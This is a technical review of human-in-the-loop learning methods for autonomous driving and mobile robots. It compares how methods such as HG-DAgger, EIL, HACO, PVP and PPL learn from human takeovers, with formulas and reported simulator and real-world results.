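HG-DAgger discards the frames recorded while the policy was in control. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that without these frames, the policy trained in the next round may behave quite differently from its predecessor. It then reaches new situations and makes new mistakes, for which there are no corrections yet. Keeping the policy's frames prevents this, but they usually far outnumber the corrections, which then have little influence on training.

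Intervention-weighted regression, the method in Mandlekar and colleagues' paper, keeps both and balances them. Let $\mathcal{D}_I$ be the frames in which the human was in control and $\mathcal{D}_R$ those in which the policy was. Each human frame gets the weight

$$w=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_R|}{|\mathcal{D}_I|},$$

so that the two sets count equally in total. In practice, the engineer draws equally large batches from each and trains by behaviour cloning on both. In the example of the parked car, there are 75 policy frames and 25 human frames, so each human frame counts three times. If the human had driven for only 5 per cent of the time, each would count 19 times.

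Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on two simulated robot-arm tasks, threading a rod through a ring and putting a pod into a coffee machine. For each method, people collected three rounds of corrections, each with about the same number of frames under human control.

| Training method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations, no corrections | 76.7% | 64.9% |
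| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Both kinds of frame, unweighted | 74.7% | not tested |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Keeping the policy's frames without weighting them did no better than HG-DAgger in the end. The weighted method also did well on data that people collected while running HG-DAgger, succeeding 87.3 per cent of the time at threading and 85.6 per cent at the coffee machine. The gain therefore came mainly from how the method used the corrections.

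The effect may be smaller in driving. Mandlekar and colleagues chose tasks in which a tiny error means failure, and they note that many different actions keep a car in its lane. The method also trains the policy to copy its own actions in every frame it drove, including the 12 frames in which it drifted towards the parked car.

### How later methods compare

HG-DAgger is now mostly a baseline that newer methods beat, often by a wide margin. *From Learning to Mastery*, a 2025 paper on human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for driving, compares it with other methods in the MetaDrive simulator. Although the human did 70 per cent of the driving in training, HG-DAgger's policy completed 30 per cent of the test drives, compared with 97 per cent for the human demonstrator.

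*Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in another simulator. On the training roads, HG-DAgger's policy earned an average reward of 110 per drive, compared with 68 for cloning and 859 for the paper's own method, iDDQN, which combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. But iDDQN trains on the same reward that the test measures, and HG-DAgger does not. Reinforcement learning without human input earned 762, so most of iDDQN's lead over HG-DAgger on these roads came from the reward. Human input mattered more on unfamiliar roads, where iDDQN earned 235, reinforcement learning alone 78 and HG-DAgger 36.

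The comparison in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) is more even, because none of the human-in-the-loop methods received a reward. A real person supervised each policy for 10,000 steps in MetaDrive. Intervention-weighted regression reached a 23 per cent success rate, with the human driving 52 per cent of the time. The paper's own method, PPL, reached 76 per cent, with the human driving 29 per cent of the time. Like intervention-weighted regression, PPL copies the human's corrections. It also predicts where the car would have gone without the takeover and trains the policy to prefer the human's action over its own at those positions. The comparison did not include HG-DAgger.

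Engineers still use the older methods as components. In one experiment in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used HG-DAgger to train the expert that supervises another policy. Shi and colleagues use a DAgger-style method to add takeovers to their training data. Corrections were scarce because people mostly stepped in at junctions and turns, so they flipped and rotated the camera images to make more, which brought the ratio to about one human frame for every four policy frames.

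The driving score, which combines progress along the route with a penalty for violations, rose from 27.0 with no corrections to 35.6 with all of them. It was 26.5 with at most 1,500 frames of human intervention, slightly worse than with none. When Shi and colleagues trained once on a fixed dataset instead of collecting data in rounds, the score fell to 12.7. They attribute this partly to having too little data, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the rounds alone.

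### What copying takes for granted

Copying a correction makes sense only if the human drove well. Cai and colleagues list among PPL's limitations its assumption that the expert always knows the best action and carries it out accurately. This assumption may be harmless in easy conditions. Shi and colleagues collected corrections from experienced and inexperienced drivers and obtained scores of 35.6 and 34.5 respectively. They attribute the small difference to the simplicity of the task, since almost anyone can steer a simulated car back onto its route. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about emergencies.

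Sygkounas and colleagues tried to check corrections afterwards. They trained one network to predict what the car would have seen and what reward it would have received without the human, and another to predict crashes. They then compared the human's actions with the car's over four steps. The human's actions scored higher in about 94 per cent of cases. However, their reward gives higher scores for smooth steering near the middle of the road, and four steps are too few to reveal a mistake that matters later.

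Even a good action can be a bad example if the policy can't observe the reason for it. A driver may slow down because a passenger points out a cyclist the cameras can't see. The policy then learns to slow down on what looks like an empty road.

One remedy is to give doubtful corrections less weight. Hu and colleagues use the weight

$$\omega=\exp\big(Q(s,a_{\text{expert}})-Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\big),$$

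where $Q$ is the estimated long-term value of an action. If the expert's action is better by 1, it counts 2.7 times, and if it is worse by 1, it counts 0.37 times. This requires a reward from which to learn $Q$. It also relies on the estimate being accurate in unfamiliar situations, where takeovers are most useful.

Copying also depends on the human acting at the right time. Kelly and colleagues warn against using HG-DAgger where people can't recognise and react to danger quickly, and a late takeover may leave only an emergency manoeuvre to copy. But Cai and colleagues point out that a person who steps in well before the danger corrects the car only in situations that are still safe, so the policy doesn't learn what to do in dangerous ones.

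HG-DAgger discards frames as if they carried no information. In the example of the parked car, the driver watched the policy for 4.2 seconds and then decided that it had to stop. HG-DAgger throws away the 12 frames of drift that led to this decision, and intervention-weighted regression copies them as if the driver had approved of them.

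## The correction as a judgement on the car's own driving

A driver who takes over from a drifting car shows the policy how to recover. The takeover is also evidence that the last few seconds of automated driving were unacceptable. The driving before that was perhaps good enough, since the driver didn't intervene. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) turned both judgements into training data. Its method, EIL, trains the policy to drive well enough that the expert leaves it alone, rather than exactly as the expert would.

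### Expert Intervention Learning

EIL assumes that the expert considers some combinations of situation $s$ and action $a$ good enough. The expert lets the car drive while it stays within these combinations, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the car leaves them, the expert takes over and drives it back.

The engineer cuts each recorded episode into segments. The policy's driving counts as good enough until shortly before the takeover, and as bad from then until the takeover. The expert's driving forms the intervention segment. If the expert needs time to get the car out of trouble, the engineer can also count the start of that segment as bad, because the car is still in a bad position.

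From these segments, EIL learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that scores how undesirable each action is, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. A threshold $B$ separates good enough from bad. Each segment puts a constraint on $Q$. Since all-or-nothing constraints are hard to optimise, Spencer and colleagues replace each with a hinge loss, which is zero when the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation:

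| Segment | Constraint | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | $Q(s,a)\le B$ | $\max(0,\ Q(s,a)-B)$ |
| Bad | $Q(s,a)>B$ | $\max(0,\ B-Q(s,a))$ |
| Intervention | $Q(s,a)<Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'}\max(0,\ Q(s,a)-Q(s,a'))$ |

The total loss is the sum of the first two losses plus $\lambda$ times the third. Spencer and colleagues set $B=0$ and $\lambda=1$. After each round of driving, the engineer adds the new segments to all the earlier ones and retrains, as in DAgger.

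Take again the ten-second drive towards the parked car, in which the policy drives for 42 frames, the human for 25 and the policy for another 33. Spencer and colleagues counted the last 15 frames before a takeover as bad. That gives 27 good-enough frames, 15 bad ones, 25 intervention frames and 33 more good-enough ones. The car drifted for only 12 frames, so three frames of sound driving get the wrong label. Suppose $Q$ currently gives these scores:

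| Frame | Current score | Loss | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (good enough) | 0.4 for the policy's action | 0.4 | Lowers the score |
| 35 (bad) | −0.3 for drifting right | 0.3 | Raises the score |
| 50 (intervention) | Left, the driver's choice: 0.2; straight: −0.1; right: 0.6 | 0.3 | Lowers "left", raises "straight" |

A good-enough frame that already scores −0.5 has zero loss, so training does not adjust its score. However, a function that scores every action exactly $B$ also has zero loss, even though it doesn't distinguish good driving from bad. Requiring scores to clear the threshold by a small margin would prevent this.

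Unlike HG-DAgger, EIL also learns from the bad frames. Spencer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fork where the expert always takes over if the car goes left and never if it goes right. The corrections show only what to do after going left, so HG-DAgger can copy them perfectly and still go left every time, because its loss is already zero. Under EIL, going left adds two bad steps to the loss. Spencer and colleagues also prove that EIL could in principle learn from takeovers alone, for example from a person who only presses an emergency stop.

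They tested EIL on a real one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. Its $Q$ was a weighted sum of a few measurements, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A human expert, instructed to intervene as consistently as possible, taught it a sharp right turn:

| Method | Expert frames until collisions stopped | All frames | Jerkiness of steering after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
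| Behaviour cloning | Never stopped (1,680 used) | 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

EIL learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control. HG-DAgger needed less, but its policy made the car weave. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which was mostly jerky recoveries. In this test, the extra labels made the driving smoother but did not reduce the expert's work. In simulation, where a program played the expert, EIL needed fewer expert frames than HG-DAgger.

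### Penalising takeovers

EIL needs someone to decide where the bad driving began. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible over time, can avoid that choice. RLIF (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the policy a reward of −1 when the human takes over and 0 otherwise. If a reward loses 1 per cent of its value for each step of delay, a takeover is worth −0.89 from 12 frames earlier, when the car began to drift, and −0.66 from 42 frames earlier. The penalty therefore fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed frame. If other drives pass through the same early situations without a takeover, the average penalty there is smaller, so most of the penalty falls where the bad drives begin to differ from the good ones.

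RLIF assumes only that the human steps in at sensible moments, not that they drive well. But in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, where random delays made the controls harder to use, RLIF did only slightly better than PVP, which does rely on the human's actions.

A penalty for takeovers can also train the car to behave wrongly. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, tried a constant penalty in their own method, HACO. The resulting policy kept the car at the starting point and completed no test drives. They suspect the penalty was badly timed. People react late, so the policy may already be doing the right thing when they take over, and it is then penalized for that.

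HACO trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\big].$$

Here a high $Q$ is good, the reverse of EIL. Training raises $Q$ for the human's actions and lowers it for the actions the human overrode. $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how varied the policy's actions are, and rewards it for exploring what the human permits. $Q^{\text{int}}$ is the expected future cost of takeovers. Each takeover costs

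$$C=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

in its first frame and nothing afterwards, where $a_n$ is the policy's action and $a_h$ the human's. If both accelerate equally but steer equally hard in opposite directions, with steering as strong as acceleration, the cost is 1. If the policy was already doing what the human does, the cost is close to 0, so a late takeover does less harm. However, the formula compares only the direction of the two actions. A policy that brakes gently when the human brakes hard pays nothing.

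Without a penalty for takeovers, the policy drove straight for the edge of the road, because it had learned that human actions had high value and that approaching the edge would produce them. A constant penalty also failed, because the car did not move at all, so the car's behavior depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

Li and colleagues tested HACO in the MetaDrive simulator, with one person supervising each run using a steering wheel. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for 8,316 of them. HACO's policy then completed 83 per cent of drives on new roads. Reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward reached 82 per cent, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,760 safety violations in training, compared with HACO's 30. HACO's policy drove slowly and yielded often, which Li and colleagues attribute to the person usually rescuing the car by slowing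 it down.

### Spreading the judgement to other frames

HACO's successor, Proxy Value Propagation or PVP, drops the takeover cost and gives the actions fixed values. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, assign +1 to the human's action in each frame of a takeover and −1 to the action the policy would have taken. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\big[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2+(Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2\big],$$

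where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma=0.99$. The second part carries the values to frames that nobody labelled. If the best action at the next step is worth 1, the current action is worth 0.99, and an action 30 steps earlier is worth about 0.74.

This is not the same as penalising the driving that led to a takeover. The human's action at the takeover is worth +1, so a formula that uses the maximum value of the next action passes a high value back to the drift that came before. The version for driving builds on TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that instead uses the value of the policy's own next action. The drift therefore gets a low value while the policy would still make the wrong move at the takeover, and a high value once it has learned the recovery. PVP is better suited to teaching the policy what to do at such moments than how to avoid them.

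Five students with driving licences and gaming experience took part in the experiments. When the human used a keyboard, the policy trained with PVP completed 86 per cent of drives on new MetaDrive roads after 40,000 steps, of which the human drove 14,600. Without the second part of the loss, it completed 22 per cent. Full PVP completed 92 per cent when the human used a gamepad and 81 per cent with a steering wheel. TD3 with a hand-written reward completed 70 per cent after a million steps, but it crashed less often, 0.47 times per test drive compared with 0.90 for PVP.

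In CARLA, another simulator, a human drove for 6,600 of 24,000 steps. PVP then completed 73 per cent of drives, compared with 60 per cent for intervention-weighted regression, 47 for HG-DAgger and 40 for HACO. All four methods drove in the town where they had trained, though, and Peng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so all these scores are somewhat optimistic.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) moved the idea from simulation to physical robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their method, PVP4Real, adds a behaviour-cloning loss to PVP, so the policy copies the human's actions as well as learning to value them. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. An operator with a joystick supervised 2,000 steps for each task, about seven minutes of robot time. The baseline was behaviour cloning on about 2,000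 steps of human demonstration.

| Task (20 trials each) | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Move straight along a corridor | 100% | 25% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoid a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Stop when a person steps in front | 100% | 60% |
| Follow a person who turns sharply (four-legged robot) | 100% | 0% |

In the corridor, the policy worked directly from colour and depth images. The cloned policy often got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. These results show that people can correct a real robot fast enough for this kind of training when it moves at walking pace and makes five decisions a second. It's still unclear whether the +1 and −1 values helped, because the real-robot tests included no other method that learns from takeovers, such as HG-DAgger, which might also have beaten cloning.

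### Extending a correction into the future

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), which Cai and colleagues published in October 2025, uses the judgement differently. Once a second, the computer predicts where the car will go if it repeats its current action for ten steps (one second). The human sees this path as dots on the screen and can take over before the car gets into trouble.

To cover the dangerous positions that an early takeover avoids, PPL assumes that the human would also prefer their action $a_h$ to the policy's action $a_n$ at each of the next $L$ predicted positions. With $L=4$, every human frame yields five comparisons, one for the current position and four for predicted ones. The 25 human frames beside the parked car would yield 125. The loss is

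$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid\tilde s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s)\big],$$

where $\tilde s$ is a current or predicted position, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta=0.1$. The first part makes the human's action more likely relative to the policy's. If the policy considers its own action four times as likely as the human's, this part is 0.76, and if the ratio is reversed, it is 0.63. The second part is ordinary behaviour cloning on the positions where the human drove.

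The horizon $L$ involves a trade-off. Cai and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and for small $\beta$, the policy's shortfall compared with the human is of order

$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how poorly the policy fits the comparisons, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the assumed human actions are from what the human would do at the predicted positions, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures the mismatch between the positions in the comparisons and those the policy visits. A longer horizon can reduce $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ because it covers more of the positions the policy would reach. But it can also increase $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, because an action that is right at one position may be wrong at a later one. For example, steering left may be right a second before the car reaches a parked car but wrong once it is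 alongside. In MetaDrive, the best horizon was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

In the experiment described earlier, five students with driving licences supervised the training, which took 12 minutes with PPL. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cai and colleagues used a neural network as the expert. The policy trained with the full method completed 81 per cent of test drives, compared with 42 per cent for cloning alone and 4 per cent for the comparisons alone. Success fell only to 78 per cent when they replaced the simulator's prediction with a simple motion model that assumes all other traffic stands still. All the experiments took place in simulation.

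Three papers tested these methods in MetaDrive with real people. The table gives success on new roads and, in brackets, the number of steps the human drove where this is clear:

| Method | Li and colleagues, steering wheel | Peng and colleagues (PVP), keyboard | Cai and colleagues (PPL), 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% (39,000) | – |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 64% | 47% (35,800) | 23% (5,200) |
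| EIL | – | – | 1% (6,900) |
| HACO | 83% (8,300) | 14% (19,200) | 11% (6,300) |
| PVP | – | 86% (14,600) | 46% (4,900) |
| PPL | – | – | 76% (2,900) |
| Human | 98% | 97% | 95% |

Every new method performed best in the paper that introduced it, but HACO then fell behind intervention-weighted regression in both later papers. The input device explains only part of HACO's decline, since it scored 36 per cent when Peng and colleagues tested it with a steering wheel. Differences in people, settings and training time may explain the rest. EIL can do much better than its 1 per cent. With a neural network as the expert, it succeeded 53 per cent of the time at wiping a table with a simulated robot arm, close to PVP's 58. Peng and colleagues criticise EIL for judging each step by itself and, in the robot paper, for needing a carefully tuned boundary between good and bad frames.

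### Adding a reward that doesn't depend on the human

Hug-DRL, the method in Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, combines human corrections with a hand-written reward for smooth driving without collisions. The human takes over by turning the wheel more than 5 degrees, and the policy resumes once the wheel has been still for 0.2 seconds. The policy then learns both to increase the expected reward and to copy the human, with the weight

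$$\omega=\lambda^{k}\big(\max\big[e^{\,Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_n)},\,1\big]-1\big).$$

$Q$ estimates future reward, $k$ is the number of the training drive, and $\lambda$ is slightly below 1, so the human's influence fades over successive drives. At the start, a human action gets a weight of 1.72 if its $Q$ value is 1 higher than that of the policy's action. It gets a weight of 0 if its $Q$ value is no higher, so a takeover counts against the policy only when the human's action has a higher estimated reward.

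Forty people took part in the experiments, ten of them in the main comparison. Hug-DRL's average reward during training was −0.49, compared with −0.55 for a version with a fixed weight, −0.59 for one that let people override the policy but didn't copy their actions, and −0.60 for reinforcement learning alone. In five new road scenarios, Hug-DRL's policy completed every test. Reinforcement learning alone and DAgger each completed 85 per cent of the tests, behaviour cloning 73, and the other two methods that used human corrections 77 and 65. Wu and colleagues think poor human actions may have made those two policies less robust.

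They also had participants supervise in two ways: continuously, and for only 30 of every 100 training drives, with the monitors off the rest of the time. Humans controlled 25 per cent of steps with continuous supervision and 15 per cent with part-time supervision, and participants reported less workload when supervising part-time. The difference in reward was not statistically significant. The difference between people who had practised for half an hour and people who hadn't (−0.21 against −0.48, $p=0.11$) was not significant either, but with groups this small, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

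### Whether staying out means approval

While the monitors were off, nobody could judge the driving, yet the log would show long stretches without intervention, and EIL would label the driving in them good enough.

A driver in a real car may have many reasons besides approval for not intervening. They may be looking at a phone, or waiting a little longer than usual to see whether the car will manage. Someone trying a friend's car may feel that grabbing the wheel would be rude. The fault may also be invisible from the driver's seat, as when the policy fails to detect a cyclist who is not in the car's path. None of these experiments measured how often curiosity or politeness keeps drivers from intervening. But most of the older drivers in the simulator study by Mok and colleagues never intervened, although they noticed that the car was driving poorly. An eye-tracking camera could identify a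 driver who is looking at a phone, but not drivers like these, who knew what the car was doing.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 frames are bad and the driver never takes over without cause. If the driver misses one bad frame in ten, 50 bad frames get the label "good enough". If the driver misses half, 250 get that label. Over 97 per cent of the good-enough labels are still correct in the second case, but bad frames are now labelled good enough as often as they are labelled bad. If the driver can never see a particular fault, every frame that contains it gets the wrong label, and collecting more data doesn't help.

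Peng and colleagues include missed faults in a bound on driving during PVP training. Let $\kappa$ be the share of steps in which the policy acts wrongly and the human fails to step in, $\varepsilon$ the human's own error rate, and $\psi$ the share of steps the human drives. The expected number of wrong actions, with later ones counting for less, is at most

$$\frac{\kappa+\varepsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

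With $\kappa=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\psi=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 1.6, and missed faults account for 1.0 of it. As the policy improves and the human drives less, $\varepsilon\psi$ shrinks, but $\kappa$ shrinks only if there are fewer faults or the human misses fewer of them.

Spencer and colleagues tested imperfect supervision in simulation. When the expert tolerated too much bad driving, the policy received neither criticism nor demonstrations and failed to learn. When the expert stepped in too readily, the policy learned more slowly because the car never reached varied situations. In another test, the expert was a neural network that often judged similar-looking situations differently, so it approved some bad driving and rejected some good driving. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Wrong approval can't fully explain why they stopped,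 because HG-DAgger doesn't learn from the moments when the expert chooses not to intervene.

The methods differ in what they do with driving that nobody interrupted:

| Method | Use of uninterrupted driving | Effect of a missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention-weighted regression | Copies it | The policy learns to repeat the fault |
| EIL | Labels it good enough | The policy learns that the fault is acceptable |
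| RLIF, HACO | Gives it no penalty | The fault costs nothing unless a takeover follows |
| PVP, PVP4Real | Passes values through it | The effect depends on the frames that follow |
| HG-DAgger, PPL | Ignores it | The policy misses a correction |
| Hug-DRL | Scores it with the reward | The policy pays if the reward covers the fault |

Among the methods that don't use a reward, HG-DAgger and PPL are the least harmed when uncorrected driving can't be assumed to be good. They still learn nothing about faults that nobody corrects, but they don't count those faults as good driving. PPL's results also suggest that a method can use a takeover as evidence of bad driving without treating all other driving as good.

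However, ignoring uninterrupted driving can make the car perform worse. When Peng and colleagues removed it from PVP's training data in CARLA, the success rate fell from 73 to 33 per cent. Some of the value of this driving comes from showing what happens after each action, and that information is correct whether or not the driver approved. Hug-DRL can use the same information and can also detect some faults the driver misses, but only those an engineer has included in the reward.

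## Late and unnecessary takeovers, and learning from cars on public roads

A takeover log records when the driver turned the wheel, but not when the driver first noticed a problem or whether there was one. In the drive towards the parked car, the car began to drift at 3.0 seconds and the driver took over at 4.2. The driver spent part of that time noticing the drift, deciding to act and moving their hands, while the car kept drifting.

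The delay is a particular problem for a policy that plans several seconds ahead. Suppose an engineer trains a six-second planner to copy the recording. At 3.0 seconds, it would learn to copy the car's path until 9.0 seconds, which consists of 1.2 seconds of drift, 2.5 seconds of human steering, and then 2.3 seconds of automated driving. The policy would therefore learn to drift first and then swerve.

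Drivers also turn the wheel too far, and the policy then learns to swerve harder than it needs to. Sometimes the car's plan was sound, and copying the driver teaches the policy to abandon a correct manoeuvre. Cai and colleagues try to prevent late takeovers by showing the driver where the car is heading. Other researchers expect flawed corrections and try to repair them afterwards.

### Repairing one person's corrections

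In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues assume that each person makes much the same mistakes every time, so a computer can learn to correct them. Participants watched recorded drives in a simulator and turned a steering wheel the way they thought the car should steer. A path planner had already computed the ideal steering for these drives, so the researchers knew how far off each person was at each moment.

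They used data from 76 people to train a network that predicts the difference

$$d_t=o_t-a_t$$

between the ideal steering $o_t$ and the person's steering $a_t$. Its inputs are the person's steering shortly before and after time $t$, and a few numbers that describe the person's habits. Because the inputs include what the person did after $t$, the network can detect that a correction is on its way but late. Adding the predicted difference to $a_t$ gives a repaired label. For a new person, the network stays fixed and only the numbers describing their habits need fitting, from the same recorded drives.

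Another 42 people each taught three policies to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. MIND MELD improved their labels on the recorded drives by 38 per cent. Its policies reached the ball 2.1 times as often as policies trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained with behavioural cloning. The advantage over DAgger tended to be larger for people who reacted later, but the correlation was modest (0.36).

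The participants labelled the car's driving without controlling it, as in basic DAgger, so some of the errors MIND MELD corrected might not occur in a real takeover. Schrum and colleagues suggest combining MIND MELD with HG-DAgger but did not test this. MIND MELD would also be hard to use in a fleet, because every driver would have to complete the calibration drives, and someone would need to know the ideal steering for them.

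### Using the policy's driving without copying its mistakes

FaithDaIL needs no calibration. Ling, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Dynamic Imitation Learning from Human Intervention with Dynamic Regret Minimization*, train on the whole drive, including the policy's own frames, but aim to imitate only the human. Let $d^\pi$, $d^H$ and $d^B$ be how often each combination of situation and action occurs in the policy's driving, in the human's driving, and in the mixed log. The method relies on the identity

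$$D_{\text{KL}}(d^\pi\|d^H)=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{d^B}{d^H}\right]+D_{\text{KL}}(d^\pi\|d^B),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. The first term on the right works like a penalty. A combination that makes up 2 per cent of the log but only 1 per cent of the human's driving costs $\log 2=0.69$. One that makes up 1 per cent of the log and 3 per cent of the human's driving earns 1.10. The second term keeps the policy close to situations the log covers.

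In practice this becomes behaviour cloning with a different weight for each frame. The drift before a late takeover is unlike the human's driving, so it should get a low weight, while automated driving that resembles the human's keeps its weight. But the weighting doesn't make the correction start any earlier, so the policy still learns to recover from the position in which the driver finally acted.

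FaithDaIL also addresses the problem that, as the policy improves during training, the early frames show mistakes it no longer makes. According to their slides, Ling and colleagues do this by training several learners in parallel and, after each round, multiplying each learner's weight by $e^{-\rho\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its latest loss. With $\rho=1$, two learners that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.7 end up with 62 and 38 per cent of the total weight. The method outperformed earlier ones in MetaDrive, where people corrected the car with a keyboard, and in CARLA, where they used a steering wheel. It also needed less human intervention data.

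### When a person chooses the moment badly

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, found that HG-DAgger can do badly even when the human is trying hard. When they replaced an algorithmic expert with a person in MetaDrive, every method they had tested with the algorithm got worse. Behaviour cloning's performance fell by 75 per cent. With the human expert, HG-DAgger did only slightly better than cloning, although it used more expert actions than the paper's own method, AdapMen.

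They conclude that people's teaching strategies are unreliable and that an objective rule should decide when the expert takes over. They seem to have tested only one person, which is weak evidence for a claim about people in general, but HG-DAgger also did badly with other people in the MetaDrive experiments described earlier.

AdapMen gives the expert control when the expert's action is better than the policy's by more than a threshold $p$, measured in long-term value. Over a drive of $T$ steps, the policy's shortfall compared with the expert is at most

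$$pT+\delta\varepsilon T^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of steps in which the expert takes over and $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate on the recorded takeovers. Take $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ again. If $p=0$, the expert drives all the time, $\delta=1$, and the bound is 10, the same as for cloning. If $p=0.005$ and the expert then drives 5 per cent of the steps, each term is 0.5 and the bound is 1. Raising the threshold much further would make the first term grow, because the expert would let more serious mistakes pass.

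A human can't easily follow AdapMen's rule, which compares the expert's action with the policy's at every step. The person would have to keep steering while the policy drives, which is the problem HG-DAgger was meant to solve.

### Moving real corrections earlier

Ren and colleagues worked with takeovers from public roads. They cite an earlier paper in *Nature Communications*, "Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles" (2026), for the idea that a deployed model can learn from such records. When a driver in their fleet takes over, the car saves data from the 30 seconds before and after, including the sensor data, the model's plans and the human's driving. After they removed recordings with gaps, 11,162 segments remained, with about four million frames. About 36 per cent of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, 34 per cent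 concerned lane changes and 22 per cent concerned avoiding obstacles.

Their method begins by making five copies of the recorded path, in which the correction starts 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 seconds earlier. If $p_t(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds after time $t$, the path shifted by $\Delta$ seconds is

$$\tau_t(k)=p_t(0.1k+\Delta)-p_t(\Delta),\qquad k=1,\dots,60 .$$

The subtraction makes the path start from where the car is at time $t$. In the parked-car example, a plan made at 3.0 seconds would normally contain 1.2 seconds of drift before the correction, but a shift of 1.0 second reduces this to 0.2 seconds.

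A shifted path may not fit the road. A driver who steers sharply into a bend would hit the inside kerb if they made the same movement two seconds earlier. Ren and colleagues discard a path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading by more than 30 degrees, but in two of the four takeovers they illustrate, some shifted paths still leave the drivable area. Shifting also makes an unnecessary correction worse, because the car would do the wrong thing sooner.

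The method therefore adds alternatives by making three randomly stretched or compressed copies of each of the deployed model's 32 paths. With the originals, the five shifted paths and the recording itself, there are 134 candidates.

A second network, the scorer, then rates the candidates. For ordinary driving and for human driving after a takeover, training raises the score of the candidate closest to the recording. In the six seconds before a takeover, this term counts only a tenth as much, and a second loss pushes the recorded path's score down:

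$$\log\big(1+e^{\,s(\tau^*)-\tilde s}\big).$$

Here $s(\tau^*)$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde s$ is an average of the other candidates' scores. The loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores 1 above that average and 0.31 if it scores 1 below.

This is an unpaired preference because it marks the recorded path as undesirable without naming a better one. A paired preference would rank one particular path above another. Ren and colleagues consider such rankings unreliable for six-second plans, because nobody finds out how the unused part of a plan would have gone.

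The unpaired loss marks the path recorded before every takeover as bad, even when the takeover was unnecessary. If many drivers let the car make a certain manoeuvre and one nervous driver interrupts it, the uninterrupted examples should keep its score high. But if most drivers interrupt it for no good reason, the scorer will wrongly learn to give it a low score.

Finally, the computer replaces the recorded path with the highest-scoring candidate, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if the candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of training data, it replaced 34 per cent of the paths in that window. Ren and colleagues then trained the deployed model on the resulting targets. They changed only the parts that propose paths and choose between them, so the model needs no extra computing power in the car.

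### What the repaired data achieved

They tested the result in closed loop on scenes reconstructed from takeovers they had kept out of training. The reconstruction technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a recorded street as many small coloured blobs, so a computer can render what the cameras would record from a new position. The table gives the percentage of scenes each model passed. An unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a dedicated signal.

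| Model | All 587 scenes | Another car cuts in | Unprotected left turn | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.87 | 86.94 | 42.55 | 40.82 |
| Direct imitation of the recordings | 75.30 | 84.90 | 63.83 | 38.78 |
| Recordings adjusted by fixed costs and constraints | 71.89 | 81.63 | 42.55 | 40.82 |
| Scorer used directly as a reward | 77.34 | 88.16 | 70.21 | 36.73 |
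| Full method | 81.60 | 92.65 | 72.34 | 51.02 |

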